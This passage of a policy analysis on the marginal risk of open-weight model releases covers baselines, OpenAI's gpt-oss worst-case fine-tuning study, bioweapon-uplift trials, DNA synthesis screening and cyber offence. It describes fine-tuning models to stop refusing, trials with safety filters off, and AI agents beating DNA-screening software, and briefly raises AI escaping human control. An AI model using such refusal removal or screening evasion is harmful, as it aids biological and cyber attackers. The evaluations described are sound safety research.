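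| Best closed model, with safeguards | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Best open model already released | 9% | 10% | 1 point |
| No developer releases any more models | 9% in two years | 30% in two years | 21 points, from all the releases together |

The developer could truthfully say that its model makes success five times as likely, or that it adds one percentage point.

Comparing a model with web search and textbooks is the right way to measure how dangerous AI help has become in total, but it exaggerates the effect of one release when attackers can already download something similar. Comparing it with the best existing open model is closer to the developer's actual choice, since this measures what attackers would gain from the release today. Comparing it with a world without further releases matters most to governments, or to developers negotiating with each other, because no single company can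 bring that world about.

A comparison with a closed model has to include that model's safeguards, because attackers outside the company can't use the unprotected version. In the example, the unprotected version might give the group a 20% chance, and the new open model would seem to add no risk by comparison.

Even a one-percentage-point increase in an attack's chance of success may be too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Suppose groups like the one in the example make one serious attempt every ten years. The one-point increase would then add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. If every success caused a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, that would be more than three times the break-even increase in the earlier worked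 example.

Baselines can exclude modern AI, for example by using the technology of 2023, or include the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent in saying which they used. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models. They point out that this would be odd in other industries, since a regulator would be unlikely to let an aviation company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

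### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public attempt to measure an open model's marginal risk is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published with gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two gpt-oss models, whereas developers had usually reported how often the model they were releasing refused dangerous requests.

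They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, relevant training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did little harm to its general abilities.

They then trained it separately for each kind of attack. In biology, it practised answering specialist questions and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and learned to use a web browser better. In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. The researchers blocked websites that contained the answers.

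They compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For most of the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3, which rarely refused those tasks.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

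Most of the models' exact scores appear only in charts, but the study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) give the main differences and the human scores.

| Test | Human expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 1 point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
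| Mistakes in published procedures | 54% | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Behind | No clear difference |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Behind | Clearly ahead |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Not given for the average | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | None | 3 points behind | Not compared |
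| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | None | Both 0% | Not compared |

The one-point lead in the first row is too small to matter. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. The model card covers the released version and ranks o3 first. Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. The released model scored about zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. All the models still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

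Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The original model never refused the test tasks, and browsing gave useful information only 4% of the time. Many failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

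OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Who chooses the comparison

The study gives good evidence that gpt-oss added little biological risk. The researchers fine-tuned their own model but not the other open models, whose worst-case abilities were therefore probably higher than their scores. The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the finding that it was not far ahead. The gaps were also small, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

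The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues used the version that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for the most an attacker could get by tricking o3 or splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. A real attacker using OpenAI's service would usually get less, so publishing a model roughly as capable as o3 could help attackers even though o3 was already available. Relatedly, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set more cautious triggers for open-weight models because access restrictions and other safeguards reduce the risk from closed ones.

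The study doesn't compare gpt-oss with other open models on cybersecurity, so it can't show whether gpt-oss is more capable than they are. In this area, the case for release rests on the model's low absolute ability, including its complete failure on the simulated networks.

The baseline also changed while OpenAI was deciding. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed in SecureBio's assessment. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI concluded that they were good enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. Those releases reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making it any less useful to an attacker.

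OpenAI chose the tests, the competing models and the threshold, and then made the release decision. It asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. The changes improved the study, but the reviewers had no power to stop the release.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI relied on "a moving target" without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI at least published enough for outsiders to criticise its choices.

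An outside evaluator could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the baseline before seeing the results. The evaluator could also fine-tune the strongest open competitors, since anyone can download their weights. That would be expensive, and Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to do it for every model.

### When small increases add up

The danger can grow even when each release is accurately compared with existing models. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk added by successive releases can compound into a substantial rise, even if each increase seems acceptable.

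Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the risk by 10% over the one before. After the tenth release, the risk is about 2.6 times the starting level (1.1^10). If attackers began with a 9% chance of success, they would now have about 23%, even though no single release would have added more than about two percentage points.

A developer could also pass the test by taking smaller steps. If the rules forbid any release that adds more than 10%, a company that wants to add 21% can publish two models in succession, each 10% above the last. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism and adds that the overall rate of increase grows with the number of developers. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because a rise from 9% to 9.9% would be hard to detect with tests like OpenAI's. A long series of real increases could therefore look like no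 change.

This objection doesn't apply to every use of marginal risk. If the added benefit of each release exceeded its added harm, the benefits of the whole series would exceed the harms too. The danger comes from treating a small increase in risk as zero. The test "does not substantially advance the frontier" does this, because it doesn't require the benefits to justify the increase. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases gradually raised it to a dangerous level.

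One remedy is to keep comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, so that the total increase in risk stays visible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports something similar. It calls judging each open release against the last "a slippery slope" and says that comparing a model with other models can be useful but should not be the only comparison.

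A fixed baseline is too strict when used alone. Once a sufficiently dangerous model is public, the test would block every equally capable model, including those that give attackers nothing new. A developer therefore needs both comparisons. If the total risk is high but the new model adds almost nothing to it, blocking the model will do little good and defences need urgent attention.

Another remedy is a cumulative budget, which limits the total increase from all releases so that developers can't evade the limit by taking small steps. If the limit in the example were a 12% chance of success, three successive increases of 10% would raise the chance from 9% to just under 12%, and a fourth would exceed the limit. But someone would have to measure every release and divide the allowance among competitors, who would otherwise rush to use it first. Developers outside the arrangement could also use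 it up.

Periodic review is easier to organise. Every six months, say, an independent body could fine-tune the best open models, measure how much they help attackers, and check whether defences have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio and colleagues' review, notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve, so a review could loosen the limit as well as tighten it. But a review could not undo a mistake, so the limit would need to leave room for models released between reviews.

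A developer can adopt the fixed baseline immediately, without anyone's permission. The budget and the review would do more to control the total risk, but they depend on cooperation.

### "Others will release it anyway"

When advocates argue that attackers can get similar help elsewhere, they use other developers' models, including future ones, as the baseline. This argument is stronger if misuse is the only catastrophic risk. If models could escape human control, each additional dangerous model would be another chance of disaster. But a terrorist may need only one good model, and a second that does the same thing may add very little risk.

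Releasing a model's weights can add risk even when an equally capable model is already available. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a company to weaken its safeguards without increasing misuse, and they apply to publishing weights too. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A well-known model that runs on cheap hardware could help people who would never have found or managed to run an obscure one of equal ability.

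The argument is strongest when the other model is already public, since the developer can download it, fine-tune it and test it. It is much weaker when the other model is only expected. Suppose a rival will certainly publish an equivalent model in six months. Withholding then prevents six months of added harm, and the public loses only six months of benefits. In the earlier example, where a release caused $300 billion of harm and brought $25 billion of benefits a year, the delay would avoid $150 billion of harm and give up $12.5 billion of benefits. The rival's plans make the decision less important, but withholding is still better. The developer could permanently lose its lead over the rival by waiting, so it has a commercial reason to find the argument convincing.

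The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous unreleased models, and each would withhold its model if the other did. If each expects the other to publish, both publish. Both predictions are then correct, yet attackers would have neither model if the companies had agreed to withhold them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could behave recklessly in this way, partly because each expects its competitors to do so.

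Each release also gives the next developer an excuse to release a similar model. In the invented example, the new model added one point to what attackers could already do. Once that model is public, a rival's equally capable model adds nothing by the same measure.

A comparison in Williams and colleagues' brief shows why "it would have happened anyway" is a poor defence. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at their mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

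Company policies differ on how certain a rival's release must be before a company can lower its safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to consider doing so if another developer was on track to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's April 2025 policy required it to confirm rigorously that another developer had already crossed such a threshold without them, announce the change and remain more protective than that developer. OpenAI's rule is less likely to create a self-fulfilling prophecy because it doesn't allow a company to act on a prediction.

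Keeping a model private protects almost nobody if attackers can download an equivalent, and Chinese open models are strong enough to make this true of many American models. But *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so this argument did not apply to the strongest closed models.

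We also can't assume that Chinese companies will publish everything. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while also ensuring "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. Policy analysts cited in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought the rules might soon change as Chinese models approached the frontier. But Chinese developers kept releasing their weights, so the possibility of new rules is not a reason to expect restraint.

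Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approving a model for its hosted service no longer counts as approving the release of the weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones.

This makes it harder to claim that DeepSeek will release its next model regardless of what anyone else does. It also means American and Chinese developers may use each other's models as baselines. If Meta justifies a release by pointing to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek justifies its next one by pointing to Meta, both can keep raising the risk while each correctly says it added little.

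## How much AI models help people make biological weapons

Measurements of how much AI models help people make biological weapons seem to conflict. AI models now answer difficult virology questions much better than virologists do, and they help beginners a great deal with biology problems on a computer. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI models were no more likely to finish the main work than beginners with only the internet.

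### From knowledge to harm

Someone attempting a biological attack needs a workable plan, the right materials and hands-on laboratory skill. They then have to produce enough of the weapon and deliver it before anyone stops them.

The chance of a successful attack is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. In an invented example, a group has a 20% chance of making a sound plan, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work, a 20% chance of producing enough and a 50% chance of delivering it. Its overall chance of success is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

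If a model raised the group's chance of having a sound plan from 20% to 80%, its overall chance of success would rise fourfold, from 0.05% to 0.2%. The group would still almost certainly fail, but the increase could matter a lot if many groups tried. If the group had no way of getting the materials, even a perfect plan would make no difference.

A test of one stage can't show how dangerous a model is. Good planning advice does not make an attack likely, and a model that helps little in the laboratory may still add to the risk by helping with another stage. Which stage is hardest also depends on the attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. A professional biologist already has much of that skill.

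### What models know

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known measure of whether a model has the practical knowledge that virologists pick up at work. SecureBio says the test has 322 questions, many about experiments that have gone wrong and some with images. The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm but leave out clearly hazardous material.

Each question lists between four and ten statements. To score, a model must choose all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries on a four-statement question and once in 1,000 on a ten-statement one. Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, but they answered only about 22% correctly.

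Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the newest broad comparison of open models. The company published it in November with Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no images.

| Test-taker | Questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | All | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, tested in April 2026) | All | 52% |
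| Human experts | Text only | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Text only | 56% |
| Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Text only | 52% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Text only | 50.5% |

Both closed and open models score more than twice as high as the experts, but the two kinds answered different sets of questions, so these figures cannot show which is ahead. All 13 open models also beat the expert benchmark on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens.

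According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models also outperform experts with PhDs at tasks closer to real work: answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

Government evaluations provide less information about biological misuse of the leading Chinese models. In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint British and American testing in July 2026, which concentrated on hacking. Scientific knowledge is relevant to biology, but neither evaluation measured how much the models would help someone carry out a biological attack.

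### Trials of planning and computer work

RAND and OpenAI published the first well-known uplift trials with control groups in early 2024, though both are now mainly of historical interest. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks, either with the internet alone or with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Participants with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers than those with only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance.

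Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025, when people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. The result contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on the model. But the trial was very small. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that such studies typically have 8 to 10 participants.

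Scale AI and SecureBio ran a trial with 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were each assigned to work on longer computer tasks either with AI models or without them. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, and those with AI outscored experts who had worked without it. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

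AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Both groups had received the main scientific paper they needed, and the researchers suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, part of the help models usually give is in finding and selecting published work. The result is weak evidence either way, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

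Amazon's trial was much larger and found less uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 people with little or no relevant training who were recruited to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biological part had 139 participants. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan using the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts scored every stage of each plan without knowing who had used AI.

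Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Radiological weapons met this standard, but biological weapons did not and showed the smallest effect of the four weapon types. The experts judged 19% of the biological conversations they rated to be as good as teaching by someone with a PhD, but the plans were still poor. The lowest of the expert panels' average estimates was a 2.6% chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties, which the study defined as at least 100.

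This is better evidence about attack planning than the exam-style questions in the SecureBio trial, because participants had to produce a whole plan. But the standard was demanding, since a model that greatly improved new plans but only slightly improved revised ones would not meet it.

Reflection ran a trial with two open models from 2026. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or Kimi K3. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

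Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial shows that most novices make no real progress in an afternoon, but it can't measure how much the models add to what novices could do with the internet, because no participants worked with the internet alone. Beam refuses about 65% of dangerous biology requests in SecureBio's BioTIER test, while Kimi K3 refuses at most 36%. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from refusals that an attacker could remove with further training.

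The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the average suggests, because one capable attacker is enough to cause a pandemic. A model that helps one person in ten a great deal could therefore be more dangerous than one that helps everyone a little. But with only ten people in the group, it is impossible to tell whether this participant scored well because of Kimi K3 or would have done so without it.

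### The laboratory trials

Before 2026, the published trials of hands-on work were very small. The Los Alamos pilot had about ten participants, all staff with no laboratory experience. Some had an AI model and others had only the internet, and the pilot found no significant difference between the two groups.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then ran the most informative trial so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off.

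The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory during the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

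Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the models mainly by how many people completed all three core tasks. By this measure, AI did not help. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on one of the core tasks, which 69% of people with AI completed, compared with 55% of those without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, at 80% against 63%. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and generally got further through the work, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

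Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The top of that range is well below the fivefold improvement that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine. Mid-2025 models almost certainly did not have an effect that large, at least on people like these. Active Site says in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect".

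According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. The institute checked the protocols' feasibility in a real laboratory. It also reported that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

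These findings conflict with Active Site's less than they seem to. Writing a protocol is part of planning, where other trials have also found large effects. Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks, both with and without AI, so a novice succeeding with a model doesn't by itself show that the model made success more likely.

### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

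*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

The age of the models cannot explain why AI helped so much in the SecureBio trial and so little in Active Site's, because both used models from the same period. Age matters more for deciding whether Active Site's result still holds, since newer models make fewer mistakes. In that trial, the AI group often received wrong answers on the task that relied most on detailed analysis of genetic sequences, and asked for the correct materials no more often than the internet group. A better model might not give those wrong answers.

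Hands-on skill is a more convincing explanation. Some laboratory knowledge is hard to put into words, such as how to keep samples clean or recognise healthy cells. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any individual AI model. Watching somebody do a task may teach more than reading a perfect description of it. During the trial, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

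The participants also may not have known how to use the models well. A test question written by a virologist contains the right technical terms and all the relevant details, whereas a beginner may leave out the important detail, miss an error in the answer or not know what to ask next. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. In the SecureBio trial, the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them.

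One weakness of this explanation is that people in Active Site's trial who used AI more heavily did no better on the task the researchers examined, so if poor use of AI was the problem, using it more did not fix it.

Finally, the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

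A larger trial could settle this. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Under any of these explanations, the test scores still measure a real ability, but one that applies mostly to the planning stage. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, still describes the gap between AI's skill on computers and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

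### People who already have some training

Most of these trials involved beginners, who may not be the most dangerous users. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more. An expert can spot a model's mistakes, ask precise questions and act on the answers. There are far fewer experts than beginners, but each needs much less help.

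The evidence on experts comes mostly from planning exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists' accuracy was 0.88 points higher with AI on a ten-point scale and the students' was 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with a clearer effect, in which biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that would probably have stopped them from working.

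Developers are finding it harder to be sure that their models won't help skilled groups. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs", in a statement quoted in Zhang's work on profiling attackers. After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio thought that the model's caution about practical details would limit how useful it was to novices, but that experts might still benefit from its high-level advice.

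A laboratory trial with trained participants would help settle how much this matters. It could use a harmless task, as Active Site's trial did, and recruit people with one or two years of experience, who might complete the task often enough for a moderately sized trial to detect an effect. Until researchers run such trials, results from beginners should not reassure anyone about attackers who have studied biology.

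### Checking DNA orders

Another defense is DNA synthesis screening. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders checks whether each one resembles a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The check works the same way whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

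This makes screening especially valuable once dangerous models are open, and it is why Greenblatt expected so much from it.

One gap in screening is that some companies don't do it. Suppose nine in ten companies screen orders, and each catches 95% of the dangerous ones. An attacker who picked a company at random would fail about 86% of the time, but one who knew which company didn't screen could order from it. Voluntary screening therefore protects people much less than its share of the market suggests. NTI describes a US bill from early 2026 as the first serious bipartisan attempt to make screening mandatory there, but a US law would still leave out suppliers in other countries.

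Screening DNA orders can also miss a laboratory that has its own DNA synthesizer, since it may not need to place an order. Nor does screening stop someone who already has access to a dangerous pathogen through work.

AI could also weaken the screening of DNA orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) outperformed the typical expert on computer tasks that included getting past screening software. The researchers did not order any DNA, so the scores do not show how often a real company would miss an order designed to evade screening. The results are still a reason for screening companies to test their systems against the best open models and to update those systems regularly.

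Screening is a good reason to worry less about a release only where it is already in force and works. A developer that cites screening to justify publishing weights should say what share of suppliers it covers and how well it performs against that model.

### Tools that design biology

Many tools that design DNA or proteins, such as Evo 2, are free to download because academic groups make them for other scientists. In December 2025, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool, as open-source software. NTI notes that it is about ten times faster than its predecessor.

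These tools could make the worst attacks more harmful, whereas chatbots are more likely to increase the number of people who can attempt a known kind of attack. A person still needs considerable expertise to choose a tool, judge its output and test the result in a laboratory, which limits the immediate danger from the tools.

General-purpose models may lower this barrier by operating the tools for their users. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 nine tasks involving biological design software. The model understood the software well and, when it cooperated, performed about as well as other leading models. It often refused, but sometimes gave part of the answer after saying it wouldn't. An open model with similar skill and no refusals would be more useful to a skilled attacker. It is much less certain how well designs made with this software work outside a computer, and researchers would mainly need to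 test that before treating these tools as a reason to withhold a chatbot's weights.

### What this means for open models now

Open models have surpassed the models in Active Site's trial. In the SecureBio trial, the closed models of mid-2025 averaged 41% on the test about dangerous human pathogens. The 13 open models that Reflection tested in November 2026 scored between 48% and 61%, though the comparison is rough because Reflection used a newer release of the test.

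The evidence suggests that a model at the mid-2025 level, such as gpt-oss, might help a beginner plan and might help somewhat in the laboratory, but is unlikely to enable many beginners to make a virus. Better models are also now free to download, so publishing another at that level would add very little risk.

Today's strongest open models are harder to judge. They know more than the models in the laboratory trial, and the best direct evidence about them is Reflection's 20-person planning exercise. Their added knowledge might still be limited by users' lack of hands-on skill, or it might prevent the errors that held back Active Site's participants. We can't tell which from the existing trials.

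Uncertainty about how much a model helps people make biological weapons matters more for an open release than for a closed one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A company that publishes a model's weights has much less scope to respond to uncertainty by adding safeguards.

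A developer should therefore want a laboratory trial before releasing a model much more capable than existing open ones. The trial should compare the new model, with its refusals removed, against both the internet and the best model already available for download, and include people with some training.

Such trials are slow. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science newsletter, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. By the time a trial of a closed model is complete, an open model may have caught up. Closed developers could shorten the delay by starting trials before they launch their models and publishing the overall results quickly. Open developers would then have some laboratory evidence about a given level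 of ability before deciding whether to release a model that has it.

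## Whether open models help cyberattackers more than defenders

A model that can find flaws in software can help criminals exploit them, but it can also help the software's makers find them first. Defenders benefit much less in biology, because knowing how to make a virus does little to help produce a vaccine. A developer might therefore reasonably publish a model very good at hacking but withhold one equally good at virology.

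### Why software may be easier to defend

Once a software company knows about a flaw, it can often correct the code within days and send the fix to every user over the internet. It can also use a model to check new code before selling it, so some flaws never reach the public.

Cyberattacks, unlike bioterrorist attacks, are also common enough to learn from. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that decoy computers set up by the security firm VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks on a single program in 23 days. With data like these, defenders can see which flaws criminals use and how soon they use them, and could notice if a new generation of models changed the pattern. These lessons come too late to affect a model that is already public, but they can improve defences and inform the next release.

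The damage from one attack is usually limited, too. In the earlier example, a pandemic that killed 30 million people cost $90 trillion, at $3 million a life. A cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage would do 1/9,000 as much harm. Even if a release caused one extra attack of that size every year, the harm would be smaller than the $25 billion yearly benefit of open models used in that example.

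Ordinary crime could matter more than rare disasters in this calculation. If cybercrime cost the world, say, $500 billion a year, a 5% increase would cancel the whole benefit.

### When repair comes too late

After someone finds a flaw, defenders still have to confirm the report, write a patch and test it, and then every user has to install it. An attacker needs only a method that works on machines that are still unpatched.

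AI can make people less safe even if it helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose attackers need 60 days after a flaw becomes public to build a working attack. The software company needs 20 days to write a patch, and users take another 30 to install it, so they are protected ten days before the attack is ready. Now suppose AI makes the attackers and the patch writers ten times faster. The attack is ready in 6 days and the patch in 2, but installation still takes 30 days, so users are exposed for 26 days.

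These numbers are invented, but real attackers are often quick. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites the security company Rapid7 for that figure. A hospital that installs updates once a month would be too late to stop most of those attacks.

VulnCheck's decoys ran OpenEMR, free software for keeping medical records that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for more than 200 million patients. On 8 November 2026, several newly found flaws in OpenEMR received public identifiers. Baines reports that attackers began exploiting five of them on the decoys within 24 hours, stealing database passwords and installing hidden ways to get back in. VulnCheck had left the decoys unpatched on purpose, so the attacks don't show how many real clinics had their records stolen. The speed also doesn't prove that the attackers used AI, because skilled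 people can exploit a newly published flaw quickly without it.

Some equipment never gets a patch. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run for decades on software that its maker no longer supports, and the owner may be unable to switch the machine off for an update. Even when a patch exists, many users don't install it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments.

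Attacks on infrastructure can also kill, by delaying treatment or cutting off heat and clean water. Such harm has been limited partly because few people have the skill to break into these systems, and they must spend hours on each one. A model that does the work by itself loosens both limits. One group could attack hundreds of hospitals in the same week, leaving each with fewer nearby hospitals able to take its patients.

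### What open and closed models can do

The most informative tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack on its own. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, was the first to finish a range called The Last Ones. Completing it requires a 32-step attack involving about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

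AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far through the cyber range The Last Ones as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. On 70 shorter tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI put less weight on the range results because it had fewer ranges than tasks, and because a model can stall on a range through poor long-term planning as well as a lack of hacking skill.

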